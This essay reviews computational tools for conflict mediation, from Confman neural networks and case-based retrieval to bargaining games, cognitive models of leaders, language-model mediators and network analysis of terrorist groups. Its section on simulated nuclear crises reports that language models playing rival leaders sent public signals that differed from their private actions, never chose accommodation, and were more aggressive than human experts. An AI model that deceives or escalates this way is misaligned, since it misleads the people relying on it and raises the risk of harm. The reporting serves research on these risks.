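In their chapter of Trappl's book, Georg Dorffner and colleagues tried two kinds of neural network on Confman. One was the multilayer perceptron, which they trained to predict whether an attempt would succeed. A linear classifier, a simpler program, gives each variable a fixed weight, adds up the weighted values and predicts success if the total is high enough. A multilayer perceptron computes several such totals, applies a nonlinear function to each and combines the results, so the effect of one variable can depend on another. For example, pressure from a powerful mediator might help in a small dispute and do harm in a large one, but a linear classifier has to give pressure the same weight in both.

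The perceptrons predicted significantly better than chance but, according to OFAI, hardly better than linear classifiers. Either interactions between variables matter little in mediation, or the records are too rough to reveal them. *Is There Method in the Madness of Mediation?*, a later analysis of the International Conflict Management data from the same New Zealand research, gives some support to the second explanation. It proposes that the intensity of a dispute changes how mediation works, and that one needs a fuller range of outcomes than success and failure to see this. Either way, if a simple weighted score does nearly as well as a neural network, a mediator can use the score and check every step by hand.

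"Significantly better than chance" is a weaker finding than it sounds. In a table of 5,066 independent attempts, half of them successful, a classifier that was right 52% of the time would easily pass the usual significance test. But the attempts are not independent. A standard correction divides their number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per conflict and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes in the same conflict. With *m* at about 15 and an assumed *ρ* of 0.3, the 5,066 attempts are equivalent to only about 960 independent ones, and 52% accuracy would no longer be significant.

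The other kind of network was the self-organizing map, which sorts cases without using their outcomes. Each cell in its grid holds the profile of a typical case. The program takes one attempt at a time, finds the cell with the most similar profile, and moves that profile and those of neighbouring cells slightly towards the attempt. After many repetitions, similar attempts lie close together on the grid. Dorffner and colleagues found clusters in the data and differences between the Cold War and the years after it. Some clustering was bound to appear because attempts in the same war share many coded facts, so a cluster is more interesting if it brings together attempts from many wars.

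### Finding the five most similar cases

A decision tree reduces thousands of attempts to a few general questions, whereas case-based reasoning keeps the individual cases for the user to read. The team began two case-based interfaces. One was to help users find which methods of conflict management had worked in similar crises, and the other to help them judge the risk that a crisis would escalate, so that aid organisations could prepare. The user describes the current crisis and the program returns the five most similar cases. OFAI intended the user to study the differences as well as the similarities and adapt the old measures to the new situation.

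The program's results depend on how it measures similarity. In a simple version, the user gives each attribute a weight, and similarity is the total weight of the matching attributes divided by the total weight of all attributes. Suppose a new crisis is about territory, the two states are equally strong, fewer than 1,000 people have died and nobody has mediated yet. The table compares it with three invented past cases. The issue has a weight of 2, and deaths and earlier mediation each have a weight of 1. The last two columns differ only in the weight for the balance of power.

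| Past case | Issue | Balance of power | Deaths | Earlier mediation | What worked | Similarity, power weight 1 | Similarity, power weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Territory | Unequal | Under 1,000 | None | Talks hosted by a neighbour | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| B | Resources | Equal | Under 1,000 | None | Pressure from a major power | 3/5 = 0.60 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| C | Resources | Equal | Over 10,000 | None | Direct negotiation | 2/5 = 0.40 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

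With the lower weight, case A is the closest precedent and the advice is to let a neighbour host talks. With the higher weight, A drops to last place and the advice is to ask a major power to apply pressure. The facts are the same under both weights, so the advice depends on a judgement about how much the balance of power matters. Equal weights would not avoid the problem. If a database had twenty columns on the parties' economies and one on the issue, the economies would dominate the comparison just because more had been recorded about them.

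Five cases are also too few to show that a method works. A method that succeeds half the time has about a 19% chance of succeeding in at least four of five cases. The interface is more useful for finding precedents that an adviser might not have thought of. It should therefore return cases from five different conflicts, since five attempts from one long war would give the adviser only one history to learn from.

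Other researchers had taken the method further. *Machine Learning for Intelligent Support of Conflict Resolution* presents PERSUADER, a program that combines past cases with multi-attribute utilities, which are numerical estimates of how much a party values each part of a settlement. These estimates make it possible to compare proposals by what each side would gain, but they require knowing what the parties want, which parties in a war have reasons to hide.

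OFAI's account of the Vienna interface records neither the expert test that it still needed nor any use in a real crisis.

### Forty-two negotiations

Daniel Druckman, Richard Harris and Johannes Fürnkranz used a much smaller dataset of 42 international negotiations, each coded on 16 features and placed in one of five categories according to its objectives. They wanted to know which features best predict or distinguish the outcome, and whether statistics and machine learning would produce the same result.

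Their statistical analysis was mainly correlations, which measure how closely two things vary together. They compared these with decision trees and rule learning. A rule-learning program typically looks for a combination of conditions that covers many cases of one category and few of the others, such as "if there are only two parties and the talks are secret, then category 3". It then sets aside the cases the rule covers and repeats the search on the rest. Trees and rules can find a feature that matters only in combination with another, which a correlation can miss. Trappl reports their conclusion that the methods together give a larger picture of what happens in negotiations.

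Forty-two cases are very few for this kind of search. If all 16 features were yes-or-no questions, there would be 4,480 possible rules with three conditions, and each would cover about five cases. If the cases fell into the five categories at random, regardless of their features, the chance that five cases all shared a category would be 1 in 625, so about seven rules would fit perfectly by chance. Chance matches are less of a problem for the correlations because there are far fewer of them. When all the methods pick out the same feature, the result is a little more credible, but it would be more credible still if they had found it in different sets of negotiations.

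### From prediction to advice

Decision trees show which facts go together with success. OFAI argues that they reveal how much each variable influences the outcome and can therefore guide decision-makers to more successful actions, but this does not follow. A mediator cannot control some of the facts in a tree, such as the number of deaths so far. People do choose others, such as the mediator's rank or strategy, but for reasons connected with the dispute. Bercovitch and Lee define a mediation strategy as the mediator's overall plan for managing and resolving a conflict, and they observe that differences in how mediators carry it out may reflect the context of the conflict.

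Mediators also choose which conflicts to enter. As Clayton and Gleditsch explain, a mediator risks money and reputation, and is likely to offer help only when it has an interest in the result and expects to do some good. Both sides must also accept the offer. Governments tend to resist because accepting a mediator suggests they cannot control their own territory, while rebels gain recognition from it. Mediation in civil wars is therefore more common where the fighting is long and intense or the rebels are strong. These choices can mislead a program that learns from past cases.

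| Mediator | Success in hard disputes | Success in easy disputes | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major power | 24 of 80 (30%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Small state | 4 of 20 (20%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The major power does better in both kinds of dispute, but it looks worse overall because it takes on more of the hard ones. A program given only the last column would recommend the small state. If the database records how hard each dispute was, a decision tree can separate the two groups and avoid this error. Confman's 218 variables help, but much of what makes a dispute hard, such as how badly each leader wants a settlement, is known only to the leaders.

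Statisticians can correct for this kind of selection, but the usual method requires a factor that affects whether mediation takes place but not whether it succeeds. Clayton and Gleditsch found it difficult to justify any such factor. Almost anything that makes mediation more likely, such as the strength of the rebels, also affects the chance of a settlement.

The predictions can still be useful. An organisation with one team of mediators and three wars to choose from can use an accurate forecast of success to decide where to send the team without knowing what causes success, but it needs to know the causes to decide what the team should do there.

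### Prediction since the book

Clayton and Gleditsch ran the kind of test Confman needed. They trained their model on civil wars from 1946 to 1992 and tested it on 1993 to 2003. They used only facts an observer could have known before the mediation began, so they left out the mediator's characteristics. The model predicted fairly well when mediation would take place, but it was notably worse at predicting whether mediation would succeed. They suggest that visible facts about a war influence whether anyone is willing to mediate, while success depends largely on things the parties keep to themselves and on how mediation changes them. If they are right, adding more columns to a database like Confman will bring only limited improvement.

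Constantin Ruhe, Meri Dankenbring and Iris Volg have since moved away from success and failure to what peace agreements contain. The final report on the project, DFG's *What can we agree upon?*, published by the German research foundation, describes a method borrowed from educational testing. Provisions are treated like exam questions of different difficulty, and the parties' willingness to compromise like a student's ability. In the simplest form of such a model, the chance that an agreement includes a provision is

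*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is willingness to compromise and *b* is the difficulty of the provision. Parties with a *θ* of 1 would have a 73% chance of agreeing on a provision with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance with a difficulty of 2. The researchers could predict both willingness to compromise and the content of agreements "with decent accuracy" from event data, and the location of the fighting was a useful predictor. Sanctions seemed to make the parties more willing to compromise in conflicts that were not about territory, but less willing in those that were. A linear classifier with a single weight for sanctions would have missed this.

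There is now a large body of research on mediation. *Blueprints and Blind Spots* (2026), a review in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, covers 395 articles published between 1966 and 2025 and sorts them by six questions about designing a peace process: why, when, who, how, what and where. Trappl wanted decision-makers to be able to ask a computer similar questions. But Clayton and Gleditsch observed in 2014 that most mediation researchers had tested their ideas only on the data they already had, so the number of articles is a poor measure of how much of the research a mediator can rely on.

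Researchers at Birmingham, Düsseldorf and Hamburg have combined machine learning with other evidence to study how to keep a civil war from starting again. According to the University of Birmingham, they used large data sets of peace agreements, statistical models, and interviews with negotiators and mediators. The interviews can reveal motives that the data sets leave out. The researchers also examined fourteen peace processes that broke down but eventually ended the violence through a settlement. Because all fourteen eventually succeeded, they cannot show how often a broken peace process recovers. BISA's *How to prevent civil war recurrence* (2026) reports, as one of the main findings, that agreements with measures to include women in post-war society reduce the probability of renewed conflict by 11% on average. Parties willing to accept such measures may already have been more serious about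 peace, so the effect might be smaller when a mediator persuades reluctant parties to add them.

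## Models of bargaining, leaders and terrorist networks

Records of past mediation rarely show what each side would privately have accepted, which may be what a mediator most needs to know. The political scientist William Reed treats the lack of this knowledge as a cause of war. *Information, Power, and War* (Reed, 2003), a journal article with the same title and abstract as his chapter in Trappl's book, uses a simple bargaining game to explain when states fight.

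### Reed's bargaining game

War is costly, so there is usually some division of the disputed goods that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, examined why leaders who consider the costs and risks may fight anyway. Reed's answer uses an ultimatum game, in which one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or goes to war. The responder accepts any offer at least as good as its reservation value, the economists' term for what it expects to get from fighting. A proposer that knew this value would offer exactly that much and avoid war. Without that knowledge, it has to choose between a generous offer, which is more likely to be accepted, and a smaller one, which leaves more for itself.

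An invented example shows how this choice can lead to war. The disputed goods are worth 1, and the proposer expects a payoff of 0.4 from fighting. It knows only that the responder's reservation value lies between 0.1 and 0.5, with every value in that range equally likely. The responder will therefore accept an offer *x* with probability (*x* − 0.1)/0.4, and the proposer's expected payoff is

[(*x* − 0.1)/0.4] × (1 − *x*) + [(0.5 − *x*)/0.4] × 0.4

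This is highest at *x* = (1 + 0.1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.35. The responder refuses if its reservation value is above 0.35, so the probability of war is 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. The proposer accepts this risk because offering 0.35 gives it about 0.56 on average, while offering 0.5 would guarantee peace but leave it with only 0.5.

Now suppose the proposer learns that the reservation value lies between 0.25 and 0.35. The average is still 0.3, but an offer of 0.35 is certain to be accepted, and a lower offer would gain too little to justify the risk of rejection. The proposer therefore offers 0.35, and war does not occur. A range of 0.2 to 0.4 would also be narrow enough, so the proposer does not need perfect knowledge.

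This seems to be a good argument for military observers, inspections and other ways of sharing information, but the responder has little reason to cooperate. If its true reservation value is 0.3, it gets an offer of 0.35 because the proposer is uncertain, and proving the truth would reduce the offer to 0.3. If its value is 0.45, it gets 0.45 whether it fights or proves its strength and is offered the same amount. All the savings from avoiding war go to the proposer. A mediator who wants honest information would therefore have to promise the responder a share of those savings.

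States may also be unsure of their own strength. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa point out that governments choose how much to spend on learning about their military capabilities and readiness for war, and that one purpose of Russia's Zapad exercises in 1999 was to assess how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be. A government that expected to have to share what it learned might decide to learn less.

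### Are equal states more likely to fight?

Reed uses the game to compare two older theories. Balance-of-power theory holds that equally strong states deter each other, while power transition theory holds that war is more likely when a challenger catches up with a dominant state. Fey and Ramsay (2011) note that the uncertainty in Reed's version concerns the probability of victory. Both governments can guess who would win if one army is ten times the size of the other, but when the armies are about equal, the result depends more on things that are hard to measure, such as morale and the quality of the generals. Reed therefore expects uncertainty to be greatest, and war to be more likely, near parity.

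Reed's article draws on statistical work on heteroscedastic probit models. An ordinary probit model estimates how different factors change the chance of an event, and assumes that the unexplained variation is the same in all cases. A heteroscedastic model lets this variation differ between cases, so a researcher can test whether outcomes become harder to predict near parity. Reed reports that as states approach parity, information gaps are greatest and militarised conflict becomes more likely. His abstract does not give the size of the effect.

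Gibler challenged this result in 2017 in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*. States tend to enter the international system in regional clusters, and neighbours then develop in similar ways, so differences in their strength change little over time. Two countries formed from the same empire, for example, might be equally strong and also have an unsettled border. The border could then cause fighting that appears to result from parity. When Gibler controlled for the conditions under which states entered the system, the relationship between parity and the outbreak of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He also found no relationship between parity and war.

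Gibler's result weakens Reed's claim about where uncertainty leads to war, but uncertainty may still cause wars for other reasons. The result also means that a mediator should not treat equal strength as a warning sign without looking at the two states' history.

The game also leaves out much of what happens in negotiations. The responder cannot make a counter-offer, and neither side worries that the other will break the agreement later. The parties divide only one thing, so they cannot trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. The game also treats each state as a single person who calculates calmly.

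### Hudlicka's simulated decision-maker

Eva Hudlicka's chapter describes a cognitive architecture, a program that simulates the steps by which a person takes in information, interprets it and chooses an action. Hudlicka does not assume that this person is calm, so emotions and personality traits change how the steps work. The National Academies, describing her general approach as of 1997, explain that it alters particular components of the architecture and so changes behaviour indirectly. For example, anxiety might reduce how much the simulated person can attend to at once, or give threatening information priority, so the programmer does not have to write a rule such as "anxious leaders attack".

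Suppose a leader receives four reports: the neighbour has moved troops to the border, refused an inspection, offered talks and sent a trade delegation. The leader's rule is to mobilise if hostile signs outnumber friendly ones. A calm leader considers all four reports, counts two of each and waits. An anxious leader can consider only two, takes the threatening ones first and mobilises. Both follow the same rule but apply it to different sets of reports. A mediator would therefore have reason to repeat the offer of talks once the troops no longer dominate the anxious leader's attention.

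According to Trappl, Hudlicka's evaluation showed that the architecture could model individual tactical decisions and that different profiles produced observable differences in behaviour. This is a reasonable first test of the software, but a program with different settings for anxious and calm people should produce different behaviour. Finding out whether the differences are realistic would require a comparison with real commanders.

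Tactical decisions are also much easier to study than decisions by heads of government. The National Academies describe another model by Fineberg and colleagues, in which the anxiety of infantry under fire depends on how often shells arrive, how large they seem and how close they land. Researchers can vary these conditions in an exercise and watch whether soldiers lie down or return fire. A president's decision may take weeks and involve advisers, party rivals and secret intelligence, and few presidents would agree to take a personality test. Hudlicka discusses how to extend her architecture to strategic and political decisions, but her experiment did not test this.

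### Peacemaker 2020

Kirstie Bellman's chapter, "Peacemaker 2020", is partly fiction, written as a lecture given in 2050 on how a peacemaking system performed in its first thirty years. Bellman designs the system by imagining that it already works and reasoning backwards to what it would need. This keeps present technology from limiting the design, but it also allows Bellman to assume that the hardest problems have solutions.

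After the story, Bellman discusses the technologies behind it. Trappl's summary lists pervasive computing (computers embedded throughout everyday surroundings), sophisticated "de-Babeling", and new ways to build and analyse databases. "De-Babeling" suggests translation, and perhaps also help for groups that use the same words differently, much like the shared knowledge base Trappl had proposed during the Cold War. Bellman adds role-playing simulation, social worlds and "story logics". The last of these presumably concerns how people connect events into a story, such as an account of who started a war, which a table of coded events leaves out.

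Some of this technology now exists in separate products. In *Re-Programming Peace*, Mathen and Sharma (2025) describe early-warning systems, digital negotiation platforms, tools for analysing the context of a conflict and simulations of public deliberation. They also warn that powerful actors may use AI tools in their own interests and so undermine trust in a peace process. This problem would be acute for a single global Peacemaker, because every government would want to know who controlled it.

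### Language models as mediators

Large language models, the programs behind modern chatbots, can take part in a conversation between the parties, which none of the tools in Trappl's book could do. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested this with a quarrel over a basketball jersey. They recruited 164 people to play the seller and 50 others to act as mediators, while an AI program always played the buyer. Some disputes had a human mediator, some an AI mediator and some none. The AI mediator used one model to rate, from one to ten, whether it should step in, and a larger model to write the message if the rating was above seven.

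The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human ones. They also suggested more trade-offs, which matter because this dispute, unlike Reed's game, had several issues. The buyer gave 57 of 100 points to a refund and 14 to keeping a bad review online. The sellers, on average, gave about 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to having the review removed. On these two issues, a full refund in return for removing the review gives the two sides 57 + 30 = 87 points together, while no refund and leaving the review up gives them 14 + 39 = 53. Evidence that AI mediators helped people find such gains more often than human mediators did was only marginally significant.

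The human mediators were novices, so the experiment does not show that AI does better than a trained diplomat. The experiment also gave the mediator, human or AI, both sides' stated priorities. In a war, a mediator would first have to get this information from parties with reasons to hide it.

One way to obtain it is to talk to each side alone beforehand. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) presents a program that interviews the parties privately and prepares a report for the mediator. In two studies of a conflict between roommates, people rated their own preparation, in the short term, about as highly with the program as with professional human mediators. A program can interview hundreds of people at once, which could be valuable in a civil war with many factions. But a rebel commander would need to be sure that the other side could not read the interview.

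Results are less encouraging across a wider range of disputes. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models as mediators in scenarios built from real conflicts in eight domains, varying conditions such as the parties' emotional reactivity, cultural identity and length of shared history. Even the best model closed only about a third of the gap in consensus that remained without a mediator. Performance also varied sharply with the conditions, so a mediation team could learn little from an average score about how a model might do in its own case.

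Role-playing simulation has also advanced. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), legal experts compared human and simulated mediations of 20 disputes on 18 aspects. They had no preference between the two in 95% of cases on the legality of the mediator's solution, and in all cases on how the mediator introduced itself. Closely imitating a mediator's formal conduct is useful for training, but it provides little evidence of whether real parties would accept the settlement.

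Simulated personality can also affect results. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition between AI negotiators that followed instructions submitted by the entrants. Warmth was crucial to success, while dominance helped agents claim more value in the deals they reached. This resembles Hudlicka's idea that traits shape decisions, although here the traits are plain-language instructions and nobody has to specify how they affect attention or memory.

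### Language models in simulated crises

A model that is helpful in a consumer dispute may behave very differently when it plays a national leader. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Their options ran from surrender to nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more aggressive than the player intended.

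No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Conflict escalated faster when both sides had high credibility, which suggests that clearer signals alone may not bring peace. In Reed's game, believable information lets the proposer make an acceptable offer, but a believable threat may persuade the other side to strike first.

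The models behaved very differently under deadlines. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only 33% of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline. These percentages come from few games, as the totals imply that GPT-5.2 played four open-ended games and eight with a deadline. Every game had a winner, and 86% ended by knockout, so the models may have had less reason to compromise than real leaders, for whom a draw can benefit both sides. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation, which gives models more chances to show whether they can cooperate.

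Payne also cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was worded and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. The last failure matters most for Hudlicka's purpose, because a government cannot rely on a model that makes all adversaries behave alike to predict how a particular one will respond.

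### Terrorism

In the book's closing chapter, Trappl explains why the standard databases of international relations are of little use for studying terrorism. One likely reason is that they cover disputes between known parties, whereas a terrorist group may be secret, hold no territory and never negotiate. Another is that its attacks can be too brief or too small to count as a war. Trappl therefore gives three examples of databases built for terrorist events.

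He then points to two methods for using them. One, time-series analysis, tracks the number of attacks over months or years to find trends, cycles or changes after a new policy. If hijackings fall after airports introduce screening, an analyst can check whether kidnappings rise at the same time. Counting only hijackings might make the policy look more effective than it was.

The other method models a group as a network of people and contacts to find better ways to destabilise it. For example, a network might consist of two cells of four people and a courier. Within each cell, everyone knows each other. The courier knows one person in each cell and is the only link between them. All 36 pairs among the nine people can pass messages to each other, directly or through others. Arresting the courier leaves only 12 pairs able to do so, while arresting a member who does not know the courier leaves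 28. The courier therefore matters more than most of the others, despite having the fewest contacts.

The calculation depends on an accurate map of the network. One unknown friendship between the cells would keep them connected after the courier's arrest, and a list of phone calls is not enough to tell an accomplice from a landlord. Destabilising a group may also make a settlement harder. A government that later wants a ceasefire will need someone who can speak for the group and make its members stop fighting, and it may already have removed that person.
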